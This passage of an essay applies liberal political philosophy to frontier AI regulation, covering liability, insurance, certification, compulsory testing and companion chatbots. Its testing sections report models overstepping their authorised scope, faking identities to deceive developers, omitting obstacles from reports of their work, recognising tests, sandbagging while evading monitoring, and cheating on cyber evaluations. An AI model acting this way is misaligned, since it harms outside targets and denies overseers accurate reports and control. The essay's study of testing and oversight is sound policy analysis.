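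Victims also have to prove who harmed them. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank login. She may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. If she does, she has to show that the theft would not have happened if the developer had been careful. The 28 attacks in the previous section show that this may be impossible to know. She also has to show that the developer was careless. Weil thinks a company that carried out the usual tests and safeguards would probably not be liable under current law if someone got past them to run a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

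Strict liability would spare her from proving carelessness, but she would still have to trace the theft to the model. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts hesitate to extend the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and usually don't apply that form of strict liability to a manufacturer once the dangerous object has left its possession. Litigation can also take years, and most claims settle without a ruling that would guide other companies. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, reports that only about half of what American defendants pay in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

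The state's poor information counts in favour of liability. Officials know less about a model than its developers do, and a sensible rule may be useless within months, whereas a court can look at what went wrong. Van der Merwe and colleagues also think that companies would find many courts harder to influence than one agency. Common Dreams' *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them* objects more bluntly, asking whether anyone wants an official like the current defence or health secretary overseeing AI. It recommends lawsuits and state prosecutions instead.

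However, judges and juries may know no more than the officials do. Liability also relies on each company's estimate of the danger, and the companies most eager to release a model are likely to be those that most underestimate its danger. Officials need to know less to require testing than to write rules for building a safe model. They have to say which abilities would be dangerous, and the test supplies information they lack.

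Negligence law can even discourage a company from investigating its model, because any findings it writes down could become evidence for a future plaintiff. A testing law removes the choice not to investigate. The resulting report helps the victim of an AI attack in some of the ways Mill's register helps the family of a poisoned man, because both records are made before anyone has a reason to lie. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that liability and regulation should complement each other, but that they would probably choose regulation if only one could govern frontier AI.

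### Forbid with compensation, or permit with compensation?

Nozick, though a libertarian, didn't insist on waiting for harm. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he asks why a society shouldn't let people violate one another's rights as long as they pay full compensation. Part of his answer is that people would be afraid. If anyone could break your arm for a fee, you would worry about it even if nobody ever did, and the arm-breakers would compensate only their victims, not everyone else who was afraid. Some injuries may also be impossible to compensate.

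Nozick distinguishes three ways society can treat an act that might violate someone's rights. It can forbid the act and punish it even if nothing goes wrong. It can permit the act if the person who does it compensates anyone who gets hurt, as liability requires. Or it can permit the act if that person compensates everyone who bears the risk, whether or not they get hurt.

Forbidding a risky act can be unfair to people who would have done it safely. Nozick gives the example of a state that forbids a man with epilepsy to drive because he might have a seizure at the wheel. He might have driven all his life without an accident, and he needs to get to work. Nozick's principle of compensation allows the ban, but the people protected by the ban must compensate him for the disadvantage, for instance by helping with his taxi fares. The principle covers only acts that most people do and that matter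 in ordinary life, so the state can forbid a man to play Russian roulette on his neighbours without anyone having to compensate him.

Training a frontier model isn't an ordinary activity, and a company that waits a month for a test is hardly in the position of a man who can't get to work. The public probably owes it no compensation under this principle. A university laboratory that could not afford the test has a better claim, which the state could meet by paying for the test. Users might also have a claim if officials withdrew a model those users depended on while everyone else kept theirs. Nozick's position is more compatible with a testing law than his reputation suggests.

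### Insuring against the end of the world

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of human extinction from AI, makes an argument close to Nozick's third option. He argues that even a strict libertarian should object to the way companies now build AI. If a factory covers your garden in lead dust, its owner should pay for the damage. If he can't pay, he has kept the profits and left you with the loss, which Soares regards as a form of theft. He should therefore need insurance before he starts. Suppose a hundred people each have a 1% chance of causing damage worth ten times what they own. None of them could pay for it alone, but if each puts a tenth of their wealth into a common fund, the fund will cover the one accident expected among them.

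Ordinary insurance doesn't work for extinction, because an insurer would never have to pay a claim and so would sell the policy for almost nothing. Soares concludes that the AI company should pay the people it endangers beforehand. Most of us would accept a tiny extra risk of death for some sum, and people already tolerate the small risk from aeroplanes flying over their houses.

Suppose a new model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, and its developer must compensate them for that risk. If each life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, the total loss would be $80 quadrillion. A millionth of that is $80 billion, or $10 per person. The $80 billion is most of the $100 billion or more that Anthropic reportedly hopes to raise from its share sale, so the company would think hard about whether the model was worth it. At a risk of one in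 a billion, the bill would be $80 million, which Anthropic could easily afford. At one in a thousand, it would be $80 trillion, and no company could release the model.

This scheme is attractive because no official has to decide whether a model is worth the danger. But someone still has to estimate the danger, and an error of a factor of a thousand can turn an $80 billion bill into a small fee or an effective ban. The price of a life is also uncertain, since someone who would accept $10 for a one-in-a-million risk would not accept $5 million for a coin toss with their life. If the price depended on what people would accept, it would be cheaper to endanger the poor. And if the company must pay and nobody at risk may refuse the payment, it is a fine that goes to the public, not a trade. Soares does not present his argument as a finished policy. He doubts that anyone could run such a scheme,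 so he favours an internationally agreed halt to AI development, enforced by states.

Some libertarians would reject the argument at an earlier step. Murray Rothbard, in *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), held that force is justified only against a threat that is "palpable, immediate, and direct", because governments could use vaguer threats to excuse any tyranny. The risk of extinction from an untested model is none of those things. Rothbard's rule, like Mill's warning about prevention, protects people from overcautious governments, but it would also prevent the state from stopping a neighbour who stored dynamite unsafely until an explosion was imminent.

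Insurance looks more practical for harms too small to bankrupt an insurer. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues for compulsory liability insurance because insurers would have their own capital at stake when they judge risks. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes an insurer, funded jointly by the frontier companies, that would enforce standards and review incidents. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base prices, but they had little data on large terrorist attacks either. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical attacks, and thinks it should do the same for severe AI risks.

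Insurers usually cap what they will pay and may refuse the worst risks altogether. If developers had to have insurance before releasing a model, an insurer could therefore block a release, much as a licensing office can. The developer would probably have fewer rights against an insurer than against an official, who has to give reasons. Compulsory insurance wouldn't avoid testing either, because an insurer would want to know what the model can do before setting a price.

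### Certificates that protect against lawsuits

Ball's 2025 proposal would use the threat of lawsuits differently. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one, submit to a yearly audit and receive a certificate. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort over harm caused by users who misused its models. If the commission found a private body negligent, it could revoke that body's licence, and every company the body had certified would lose protection. Companies would therefore have a reason to avoid the most lenient certifier.

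Ball compares AI to the telephone network. If a fraudster rings a thousand pensioners, the victims can't sue the phone company. But an AI system, unlike a phone company, can give the fraudster expert advice. Ball also imagines a world of apes in which someone discovers and sells spring water that gives them human intelligence, and asks whether the seller should be liable for everything that anyone then does with it. The example shows why liability for all misuse would be absurd, but not that a developer should escape liability for a specific danger it could have discovered and reduced.

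Despite this protection, victims could still sue if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. They could also sue over the company's own use of a model, for instance if one escaped during an internal test and started defrauding people. The Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal evaluation, would probably fall under this exception. Ordinary claims over workplace accidents or unsafe buildings would remain, as would claims under civil rights, consumer protection and environmental statutes. Ball suggests that lawmakers could also restrict the protection to smaller harms, such as those with less than $500 million of property damage. In a later, far more generous version on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, certified developers would have protection from all tort liability in the state.

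The scheme coerces developers less than a testing law would, since they can decline to take part. But once a developer satisfies a certifier, victims of misuse, such as a woman whose savings disappear, lose the right to sue it without being asked. Under the harm principle, it is odd to require the developer's consent but not the victim's. The scheme could be justified if the audits prevented more harm than the lost lawsuits would have, but showing this takes the same kind of evidence that a compulsory scheme needs.

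The incentive to get a certificate is also weakest for the most catastrophic harms. In Ball's own example of the $5 trillion attack, a company would gain little from protection against a claim that would bankrupt it many times over. The Dispatch argues that companies would seek protection mainly because they can't predict what courts will do, so they would have less reason to get a certificate as courts became better at handling AI cases.

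California has adopted independent auditors for AI but dropped the legal protection first proposed for the developers they certify. An early version of its bill SB 813 gave certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage unless they had caused the harm intentionally, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 does not require audits, and it makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Victims can therefore still sue, but companies have less reason to volunteer for an audit than they would have had under the early version.

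### Who has to prove what?

Each of these schemes needs a rule for unclear evidence. If a month of tests doesn't settle whether a model is safe, either the developer may release it because nobody has shown that it is dangerous, or the developer must wait because nobody has shown that it is safe.

Liberals traditionally put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. Mill wrote in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that the presumption is "in favour of freedom and impartiality", and Feinberg thought coercion always needs a special justification. One reason is that people should not have to ask permission to live their lives. Another is that nobody can prove something is harmless in every circumstance, so a state that demands such proof can forbid whatever it likes. Putting the burden on the state therefore helps protect against the abuse Mill feared from preventive government.

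The precautionary principle, by contrast, supports acting before harm is certain. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage to the environment. This only stops governments from using doubt as an excuse. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists drew up in 1998, is stronger and puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. Supporters of the stronger version could say that the liberal presumption exists to protect people, and that the people living near a reactor are at least as entitled to protection as the company that wants to build it.

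The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precaution carries risks of its own. A state that blocks nuclear power may end up burning more coal, which also kills people. Likewise, a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software could help the hospital repair them, and delaying its release leaves the flaws in place. If the state must avoid every action that might cause serious harm, it may neither allow the release nor delay it. A delay does more than withhold a benefit, because the state is stopping a willing developer from helping the hospital, so any account of proportionality has to count the patients who suffer as a result.

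Sunstein's objection defeats a precautionary principle that applies to everything, but not a narrower one. Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) limits the principle to cases in which the probabilities are unknown, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care relatively little about what they would gain by taking the risk. Requiring a short test of a model that might help someone start an epidemic plausibly meets all three conditions, since people would lose only a few weeks' use of the model. A permanent ban on advanced AI fails the last condition, at least for people waiting for a cure that such AI might help find.

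The burden of proof can shift between the state and the developer. Before requiring tests, the state should have to show a credible way that a class of models could lead to mass harm. If a test then finds that a model can give a novice working instructions for a pathogen, the state can reasonably require the developer to show that its safeguards work, because the danger is no longer speculative. If the test finds no danger, the presumption of freedom should return.

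The law must also specify what happens if officials don't finish their review. A licensing office has little reason to hurry, because the public will blame it for a disaster but hardly notice a delayed product. If the model could go on sale once a deadline passed, officials would have to find a reason to stop it or ask for more time. That rule would be more liberal, but an understaffed office could let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline.

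## Does testing prevent enough harm to justify compelling it?

The harm principle cannot justify a testing law that prevents no harm to others, however good the law's purpose. Testing prevents harm only if someone acts on the result, for instance by repairing the model, holding it back or warning the people it could hurt. Testers and companies did all of these things in 2026, mostly without being legally required to.

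SecureBio, a group that assesses biological risks from AI, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders so that nobody can simply buy the genes of a deadly virus, and SecureBio measured whether the model would help someone get past that screening. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with its outer filters switched off refused only 2.1% of requests for such help, although earlier test versions had refused all of them. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with their full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix matters mainly if someone tricks the filters or OpenAI turns them off for a customer it wrongly trusts.

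In late September OpenAI decided not to release the previous update, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Before OpenAI released an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, in September, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested in a simulation whether it would carry out supply chain attacks, in which someone inserts harmful code into software that other people use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack on targets outside its assignment, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against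 accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as permission. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally attacked others.

AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks. OpenAI released the model with the filters on, and nobody knows whether AISI's finding has prevented any harm.

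In the last case, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberate way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 per run. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then urged organisations to reassess their defences and to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. A hospital that takes this advice becomes safer without anyone stopping OpenAI from selling the model, but the warning came two weeks after sales began.

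### What would compulsion have added?

These cases are good evidence that testing is useful, but weaker evidence that it needs to be compulsory. EU law already makes developers test their own models, but it did not require OpenAI to give a British institute early access to GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI did so anyway. The coercion in a testing law can be justified only by the harm it prevents that voluntary tests don't, and there would be hardly any such harm if every company always behaved like this.

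One reason to expect compulsory testing to prevent some extra harm is that a company can stop testing voluntarily. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before its rival Anthropic's stock market debut and while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A company in that position has a lot to lose from an awkward result. It can also choose which results to treat as disqualifying. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model reported its work to users. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2, which found that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI released it anyway. That may have been reasonable, since the two models did about equally well on most other tests of whether they behave as intended. But nobody outside the company could have made it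 apply a consistent standard.

Outside testers also run different tests from the developer's. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. In AISI's test, Astra did much worse than Sol. Both results can be true, because the tests put the models in different situations. But someone who had seen only OpenAI's figures would have thought that the new model had stopped overstepping its instructions. A law that guaranteed outside evaluators access to models would ensure that the seller doesn't choose all the tests.

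Compulsory testing would make the most difference at companies that refuse all outside testers. How much harm it would prevent there depends on how many such companies there are and how dangerous their models are, which is hard to find out without outside testing.

### What do the tests miss?

Nobody can try every use of a model in advance. Häggström points out that, since GPT-4, people have kept discovering new abilities in frontier models for many months after their release. Test results also depend on the tester's budget. AISI found that models' measured capability changes when testers let them use more computing power. For reasons like this, AISI treats its results on Zero Energy as a minimum.

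A test can also exaggerate the danger. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Zero Energy was easier than a real target because no human defenders were watching, AISI had turned off one of the Windows protections, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

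Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found signs that GPT-6 Astra recognised a test in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more such signs than GPT-6 Astra. Testers often look for these signs in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so they could miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it.

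Transformer, a publication about AI, reports the worry that Astra pretends to behave well to pass tests. But an agent that thinks it is in a simulation might instead attack more freely, because nobody real would suffer. AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its Astra results, so the 29.2% figure could be too high or too low.

A model could also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025 Häggström complained that OpenAI's safety framework did not yet test for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports his concern. It reports that the model could underperform on tests undetected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, though this doesn't show that it would do so unprompted. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra did hold back on biology tests. The outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements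 on these tests, while SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. The results could also differ because the two groups asked different questions.

Some harm happens too early for a release test to prevent. The Hugging Face break-in began during an evaluation, and agents took unauthorised actions against outsiders while AISI was testing them with internet access. The software developer Simon Willison called AISI's incident "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had removed the agents' filters as well as giving them internet access. OpenAI now says it has to guard against severe cyber harm during development as well as before release, and it has introduced tests that can block a model from internal use. A law that applied only to releases would miss these dangers, and one that ordered more tests without requiring secure conditions could cause the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

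### Is Häggström right that testing doesn't work?

Häggström writes of the "bankruptcy" of the tests AI companies run before release. Besides the problem of coverage, he thinks the tests are circular, because their results are useful only if the model isn't deceiving the testers, and whether it would deceive people is one of the things being tested. He adds that a model has to be running before anyone can test it, so a dangerously persuasive one could manipulate the staff who are checking how persuasive it is. He concedes that testing "seems to have worked" so far, in the sense that no released model has caused a disaster for society as a whole, but he attributes this mostly to the models' limited abilities.

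These arguments count heavily against trusting a good result and much less against trusting a bad one, because a model can hide an ability but can't display one it lacks. Whatever GPT-6.2 Astra believed about its situation, it got into Zero Energy 12 times. Testers do have to check how a model succeeded, since AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evidence about a model's inclinations is weaker, because a model that thinks its situation isn't real might do things it would not do elsewhere. Even so, AISI's results gave OpenAI a reason to watch for a specific kind of attack.

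The harm principle doesn't require a test to catch every dangerous model. Car inspections save lives even though they miss some bad brakes. If tests sometimes lead a company to fix a model that would otherwise have helped someone make a weapon, a testing law meets the principle's first requirement. The SecureBio case suggests that this can happen, though it doesn't show how often.

Häggström's argument does count against laws that treat a passed test as proof of safety. A hospital that is careful with an untested agent might give a certified one unrestricted access to its patient records. If enough people became less careful in this way, the law could cause more harm than it prevented. OpenAI gave a similar caution about its own results, noting that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

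Jeffrey Depp argues in *Certified Uncertain*, an essay published by the Committee for Justice, that because no finite set of tests can show that a model is safe, the state should not make its release depend on passing them. He wants companies to keep testing throughout a model's life, and the state to stay out of the decision to release. Häggström starts from nearly the same premise, but he puts the burden of proof on developers and wants "fierce regulation" to stop them. Their dispute is therefore mostly about who should bear the consequences of not knowing whether a model is safe, and better evidence about today's tests would not settle it.

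### Who pays for the false alarms?

Tests that catch dangerous models will also flag some safe ones. Suppose developers want to release 100 models, of which 2 are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. These figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, because nobody knows the real ones.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
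| Flagged | 1.6 | 9.8 | 11.4 |
| Passed | 0.4 | 88.2 | 88.6 |
| Total | 2 | 98 | 100 |

The test flags about 11 models, and only about 14% of those are dangerous. If the state permanently banned every flagged model, it would stop about six safe models for every dangerous one. The test is fairly accurate for a test of its kind, but there are so many more safe models than dangerous ones that even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

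The result depends heavily on what share of models are dangerous. If 20 of the 100 were dangerous, the same test would flag 16 of them and 8 safe ones, so two-thirds of its flags would be correct. If only one model in a thousand were dangerous, fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct. A law that covers only the most powerful models therefore raises fewer false alarms for each dangerous model it catches, provided that more powerful models are more likely to be dangerous.

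On the harmful-conduct reading of Mill, banning the ten safe models looks unjust to their developers, since the models would have hurt nobody. The developers could complain that the state is punishing them for resembling someone else. On the harm-prevention reading, a ban could be justified, but each developer should carry only a fair share of the burden. It is hard to call it a fair share when a developer loses a product that took a year and a billion dollars to build because of a test that is wrong six times out of seven.

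A temporary hold is easier to justify. Few people would knowingly board an airliner with a 14% chance of a fatal fault, and airlines ground planes on far weaker suspicions until an engineer has inspected them. Most of those planes then fly again. Developers of safe models likewise can't know that their models are safe until someone has investigated further.

Suppose that a flag leads to a second test, as accurate as the first and with independent errors. It would flag 1.28 of the 1.6 dangerous models and about one of the 9.8 safe ones. More than half of the models flagged twice would be dangerous, and the state would stop about one safe model in every hundred tested instead of ten. But more dangerous models would get through, 0.72 in every hundred instead of 0.4. Many people would reject that trade-off if the harm were an epidemic, though lawmakers could reduce the number missed by making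 the second test more sensitive than the first. The errors may also not be independent, since a model that recognises one test may well recognise the other.

The example leaves out the most useful response to a flag, which is to fix the model. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions to test a week later. When a model can be repaired that quickly, a correct flag leads to a safer model, a false alarm means some extra work for the developer, and the developer keeps its product either way.

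### What does testing cost?

SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, and OpenAI released the model 22 days later. Much of the testing probably overlapped with OpenAI's own preparations, so it may not have delayed the release. A June 2026 executive order by President Trump set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners get it. If a compulsory test held up every release by three weeks, catching 1.6 dangerous models would delay the 98 safe models in the example by a total of 294 weeks, or more than five and a half years.

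A three-week testing delay is less harmful than it sounds, because customers could keep using the previous model and would lose only the new one's improvements for that time. That might slow a programmer's work a little. It could matter much more to a research group close to finding a treatment, and a sensible law would let officials shorten the test or give such a group supervised access in the meantime. Customers lose more when a model is held back after a bad result. OpenAI's customers waited nearly two months between the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement.

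The cost of testing matters less to the largest companies. A typical attempt on Zero Energy costs a few hundred dollars at most, though building the network took months of skilled work. Depp uses the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in to show how expensive it is to understand an incident properly. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site and used about $400,000 of donated computing credits. They reviewed about 1,300 long transcripts with the help of AI agents that sometimes made mistakes, and reached preliminary answers. For OpenAI, $400,000 is very little, but it could pay several engineers at a start-up.

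Depp worries mainly that rules of this kind protect big companies from small ones. Large developers can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over billions of dollars in revenue, while a start-up or a group that publishes its model's weights can't. He cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries often "acquire" their own regulation and turn it to their benefit. Customers lose too, because less competition means higher prices and worse products, and Mill valued free trade for that reason.

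Lawmakers can respond by exempting small companies, as most of the current bills do. But Depp also objects to thresholds, because size is a poor measure of danger and thresholds draw attention away from how people deploy a model. Lower thresholds would cover more of the small but dangerous models but hurt competition more, so no threshold resolves both objections. Public funding would help more, because a small company mainly loses time if a government institute pays for and runs the tests.

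### Would an "FDA for AI" work?

The usual model for a licensing law is the approval of new medicines by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company has to run trials and may not sell the drug until officials accept the results. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the agency, and Carson Ezell doubt that a simple copy would suit frontier AI. The product is hard to define, and nobody can give a probability for many of the harms. The risks may spread from one person to another, and several companies may share in building and deploying a single system. They think better tests and experience with milder rules could overcome some of these difficulties.

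Requiring approval is easier to justify for AI than for drugs in one respect. A drug mainly endangers the patient who takes it, which is why the philosopher Jessica Flanigan objects that approval overrides patients' own choices. An AI model that helps someone attack a water supply endangers people who never chose to use it, and the harm principle is about preventing harm to people like them.

AI safety tests provide much weaker evidence than drug trials do. A drug trial tests a particular dose for a particular disease by giving one group the drug and another a placebo, then counting who gets better and who gets ill. Nobody can give a model to some terrorists, withhold it from others and compare the results, and a model has no single use to test. Customers also connect models to new tools and sometimes retrain them after release, so the system in use may differ from the one tested.

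The FDA's most famous success, keeping thalidomide off the US market, owed more to delay than to testing. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative in the United States. Under the law of the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better data, and each request restarted the 60 days. The company's animal studies had made the drug look remarkably safe. Late in 1961 doctors in other countries linked it to severe birth defects, which eventually affected some 10,000 babies worldwide. Kelsey had not predicted this, but her requests kept the drug off the market until the evidence arrived. Some babies in the United States were still harmed because the company had given the drug to more than a thousand American doctors for trial use.

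Delaying a model's release helps if people learn something in the meantime, which they don't if the model sits in a queue. A month of closely watched use by a limited group might reveal a danger that no tester thought of. Watching what happens in other countries is less of a safeguard with AI, though, because an accident with a powerful model abroad might also cause harm at home.

Thalidomide led Congress to require proof that drugs work, in addition to proof that they are safe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that this law had more than halved the number of new drugs and that patients lost more from it than they gained. Other researchers dispute his figures, but a regulator that counts only the harm it prevents will miss losses of this kind. The harm principle also doesn't support requiring proof that AI models work, since a model that merely works badly disappoints its buyer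 without endangering anyone else.

Depp calls drug approval expensive, slow and centralised. Instead of "an FDA for AI", he wants AI developers to work the way drug manufacturers do under the FDA's manufacturing guidance. Under that guidance, companies must build quality into a product because testing cannot add it. They design a reliable process, check it, and keep checking after sales begin, and they may choose their own methods. But Depp also explains that the manufacturing rules set a legally enforceable minimum, and that drug companies must support their processes with evidence. Since the practice he admires is compulsory and he mainly objects to the power to forbid a sale in advance, his analogy fits a duty to test quite well.

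Depp also warns that approval could block lawsuits, a problem that supporters of licensing should take seriously. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a medical device barred patients from suing under state law over its approved design and labelling. An AI licence might likewise prevent victims of a wrongly approved model from suing, even though the test had failed to protect them. A licensing law can avoid this by stating that approval is no defence in court, as Depp recommends for any federal evaluation.

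### What does proportionality require?

Depp thinks the right question about any safeguard is how much additional risk it removes in a particular use, what it costs, and how it compares with the alternatives. Someone who accepts the harm principle can agree with almost all of that. The answer depends on how much the law compels.

A duty to publish a safety plan or test results places little burden on developers, so justifying it requires only a plausible risk of serious harm to others and some reason to think that somebody will use the information. The warning that followed the Zero Energy result meets that condition. But a detailed account of how a model defeated a network could help the next attacker, so the full results should sometimes go only to officials or to the organisations at risk.

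Compulsory testing is justified only if the models it covers could credibly cause grave harm and the tests sometimes detect that danger. The evidence from 2026 meets this standard for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Compulsory access for outside evaluators also requires a reason to think that the company's own tests fall short, and the opposite results for Astra provide one. The tests should take weeks, not months, and run where the models can't reach outsiders. Officials should drop any test that never changes what a company does, since it would restrict developers without preventing harm.

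To justify stopping a model, the state needs evidence about that model. On the invented figures above, one flag is enough to justify a short hold for further testing, but far from enough to justify a ban. During the hold, the developer should have a chance to repair the model and a right to challenge the finding. If a second test confirms the danger and repairs fail, the state can fairly keep the model off the market while the danger remains, because the developer can no longer object that its product threatens nobody.

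A licence is the hardest to defend, because it holds back every covered model until officials are satisfied, including the many that no test has flagged. It adds little to a testing duty combined with a power to stop dangerous models, except where a model cannot be stopped after release, as when its weights are published. A short, mandatory review before a developer publishes the weights of a very capable model could be proportionate even if most of those models are harmless, because a mistake would be permanent. Present tests are too weak to justify making every release wait for permission when a company runs the model on its own servers and can switch it off the same day.

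## May the state require tests to protect adults who accept the risk?

Someone who downloads a companion chatbot, a program that acts as a friend or lover, has chosen to use it, unlike people who drink from a reservoir poisoned with an AI model's help. Suppose the chatbot keeps her up every night, agrees with whatever she says and gradually replaces her friends. She is worse off, but Mill thought the state should not protect competent adults from their own choices.

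Laws on frontier models mostly don't cover this kind of harm. Harm to a thousand users in separate conversations would probably not count as a single incident under the FRONTIER Act. A state that wants companies to test how chatbots affect their users needs another law and another justification.

Mill protects two kinds of conduct in *On Liberty*. One affects only the person who acts. The other affects people "only with their free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation". Selling a chatbot affects the user, so Mill can protect it only as conduct of the second kind, and whether he does depends mostly on whether her consent is real. If she has consented, any harm to her gives the state no reason to stop the sale. If the company hid the danger from her, it has harmed someone else without her consent, and the ordinary harm principle applies. The state would then be protecting her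 from the company, which isn't paternalism.

### Should only harm without consent count?

Saunders draws on Mill's remark about consent to argue that only non-consensual harm can justify interference. This version of the harm principle explains why the state should leave a gay couple alone, since each partner accepts any harm the relationship may bring. It also explains why someone may briefly hold back the man at the unsafe bridge.

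Mill's remarks on slavery are harder to reconcile with the harm principle. He thought that the law should not enforce a contract to sell oneself into slavery, because a man who gives up his freedom for ever can't appeal to freedom to defend the choice. Mill also believed that slavery corrupts the master, but he didn't base his argument on that. Saunders takes him to mean that consent to slavery is incoherent, so the harm is non-consensual.

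That is the least convincing part of his case. A father who sells himself to feed his children may fully understand what he is doing. Feinberg's argument against enforcement was more practical. He argued that courts can't reliably tell the rare genuine volunteer from people who are desperate or deceived.

Saunders makes a similar argument about consent to serious injury. If consent removes the state's reason to interfere, the state seemingly must let a man have his healthy leg cut off for fun. Saunders replies that such consent is often defective, and that the state may step in until it knows whether the consent is genuine. If it can't tell, it may forbid the act, as long as the harm prevented outweighs the lost liberty.

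Another objection is that "consensual harm" makes no sense, because nobody can be injured by something he has agreed to. Saunders answers that a person who consents can still be harmed, even though he isn't wronged. A boxer whose nose is broken in a fight he agreed to has been harmed, but he can't complain that his opponent wronged him.

Saunders's principle might also seem to allow too much paternalism. He says it only allows the state to consider harm that people do to themselves without consenting to it. The state must still weigh the costs of acting, and whoever wants to interfere must show that the consent isn't genuine.

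Applied to a chatbot, his version depends on what the user has agreed to. Saunders suggests that Mill may have thought consent to an activity extends to the consequences a person knows it has. Someone who downloads a companion chatbot presumably accepts that it will waste some of her time. If she has no idea that it might encourage her to stop taking her medication, she hasn't consented to that. She needs to know only what a sensible person would want to know before deciding. Saunders adds that the proof of consent should be stronger where the risk is greater. Ticking a box may be enough to accept the risk of wasted time, but not the risk of a breakdown.

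The argument for forbidding an act altogether could easily justify too many bans. Nobody can interview a hundred million chatbot users, so an official could always say that some of them had not really consented and ban the product for everyone. A ban on removing legs without a medical reason restricts very little liberty, because the act is irreversible and almost nobody wants it done. Banning a chatbot that millions of people enjoy would restrict far more.

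### How voluntary does a choice have to be?

In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg defines a fully voluntary choice as one that a competent person makes without coercion, manipulation, ignorance or a temporary disturbance such as exhaustion or rage. Few real choices meet that standard, so Feinberg asks whether a choice is voluntary enough. The more serious, likely and irreversible the harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be.

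Feinberg imagines three patients who ask for a drug that the doctor says will harm them. The first insists that the doctor is wrong about the drug. He is making a factual mistake, so the state may side with the doctor. The second says he wants the drug because it will harm him. The state may suspect that something is wrong with him and check before it lets him proceed. The third says he knows about the harm but thinks the pleasure is worth it. Feinberg would let him have the drug.

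People can be mistaken about what they are doing as well as about the consequences. In *Weak Paternalism*, an extract by the philosopher C. L. Ten on The Victorian Web, a doctor takes liberties with a patient by pretending to give her a special treatment. She knows what is happening to her body, but not what kind of act it is. A lonely man who thinks a chatbot is a real woman is making the same kind of mistake, and a list of the chatbot's side effects would not correct it. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to tell users that they aren't talking to a human.

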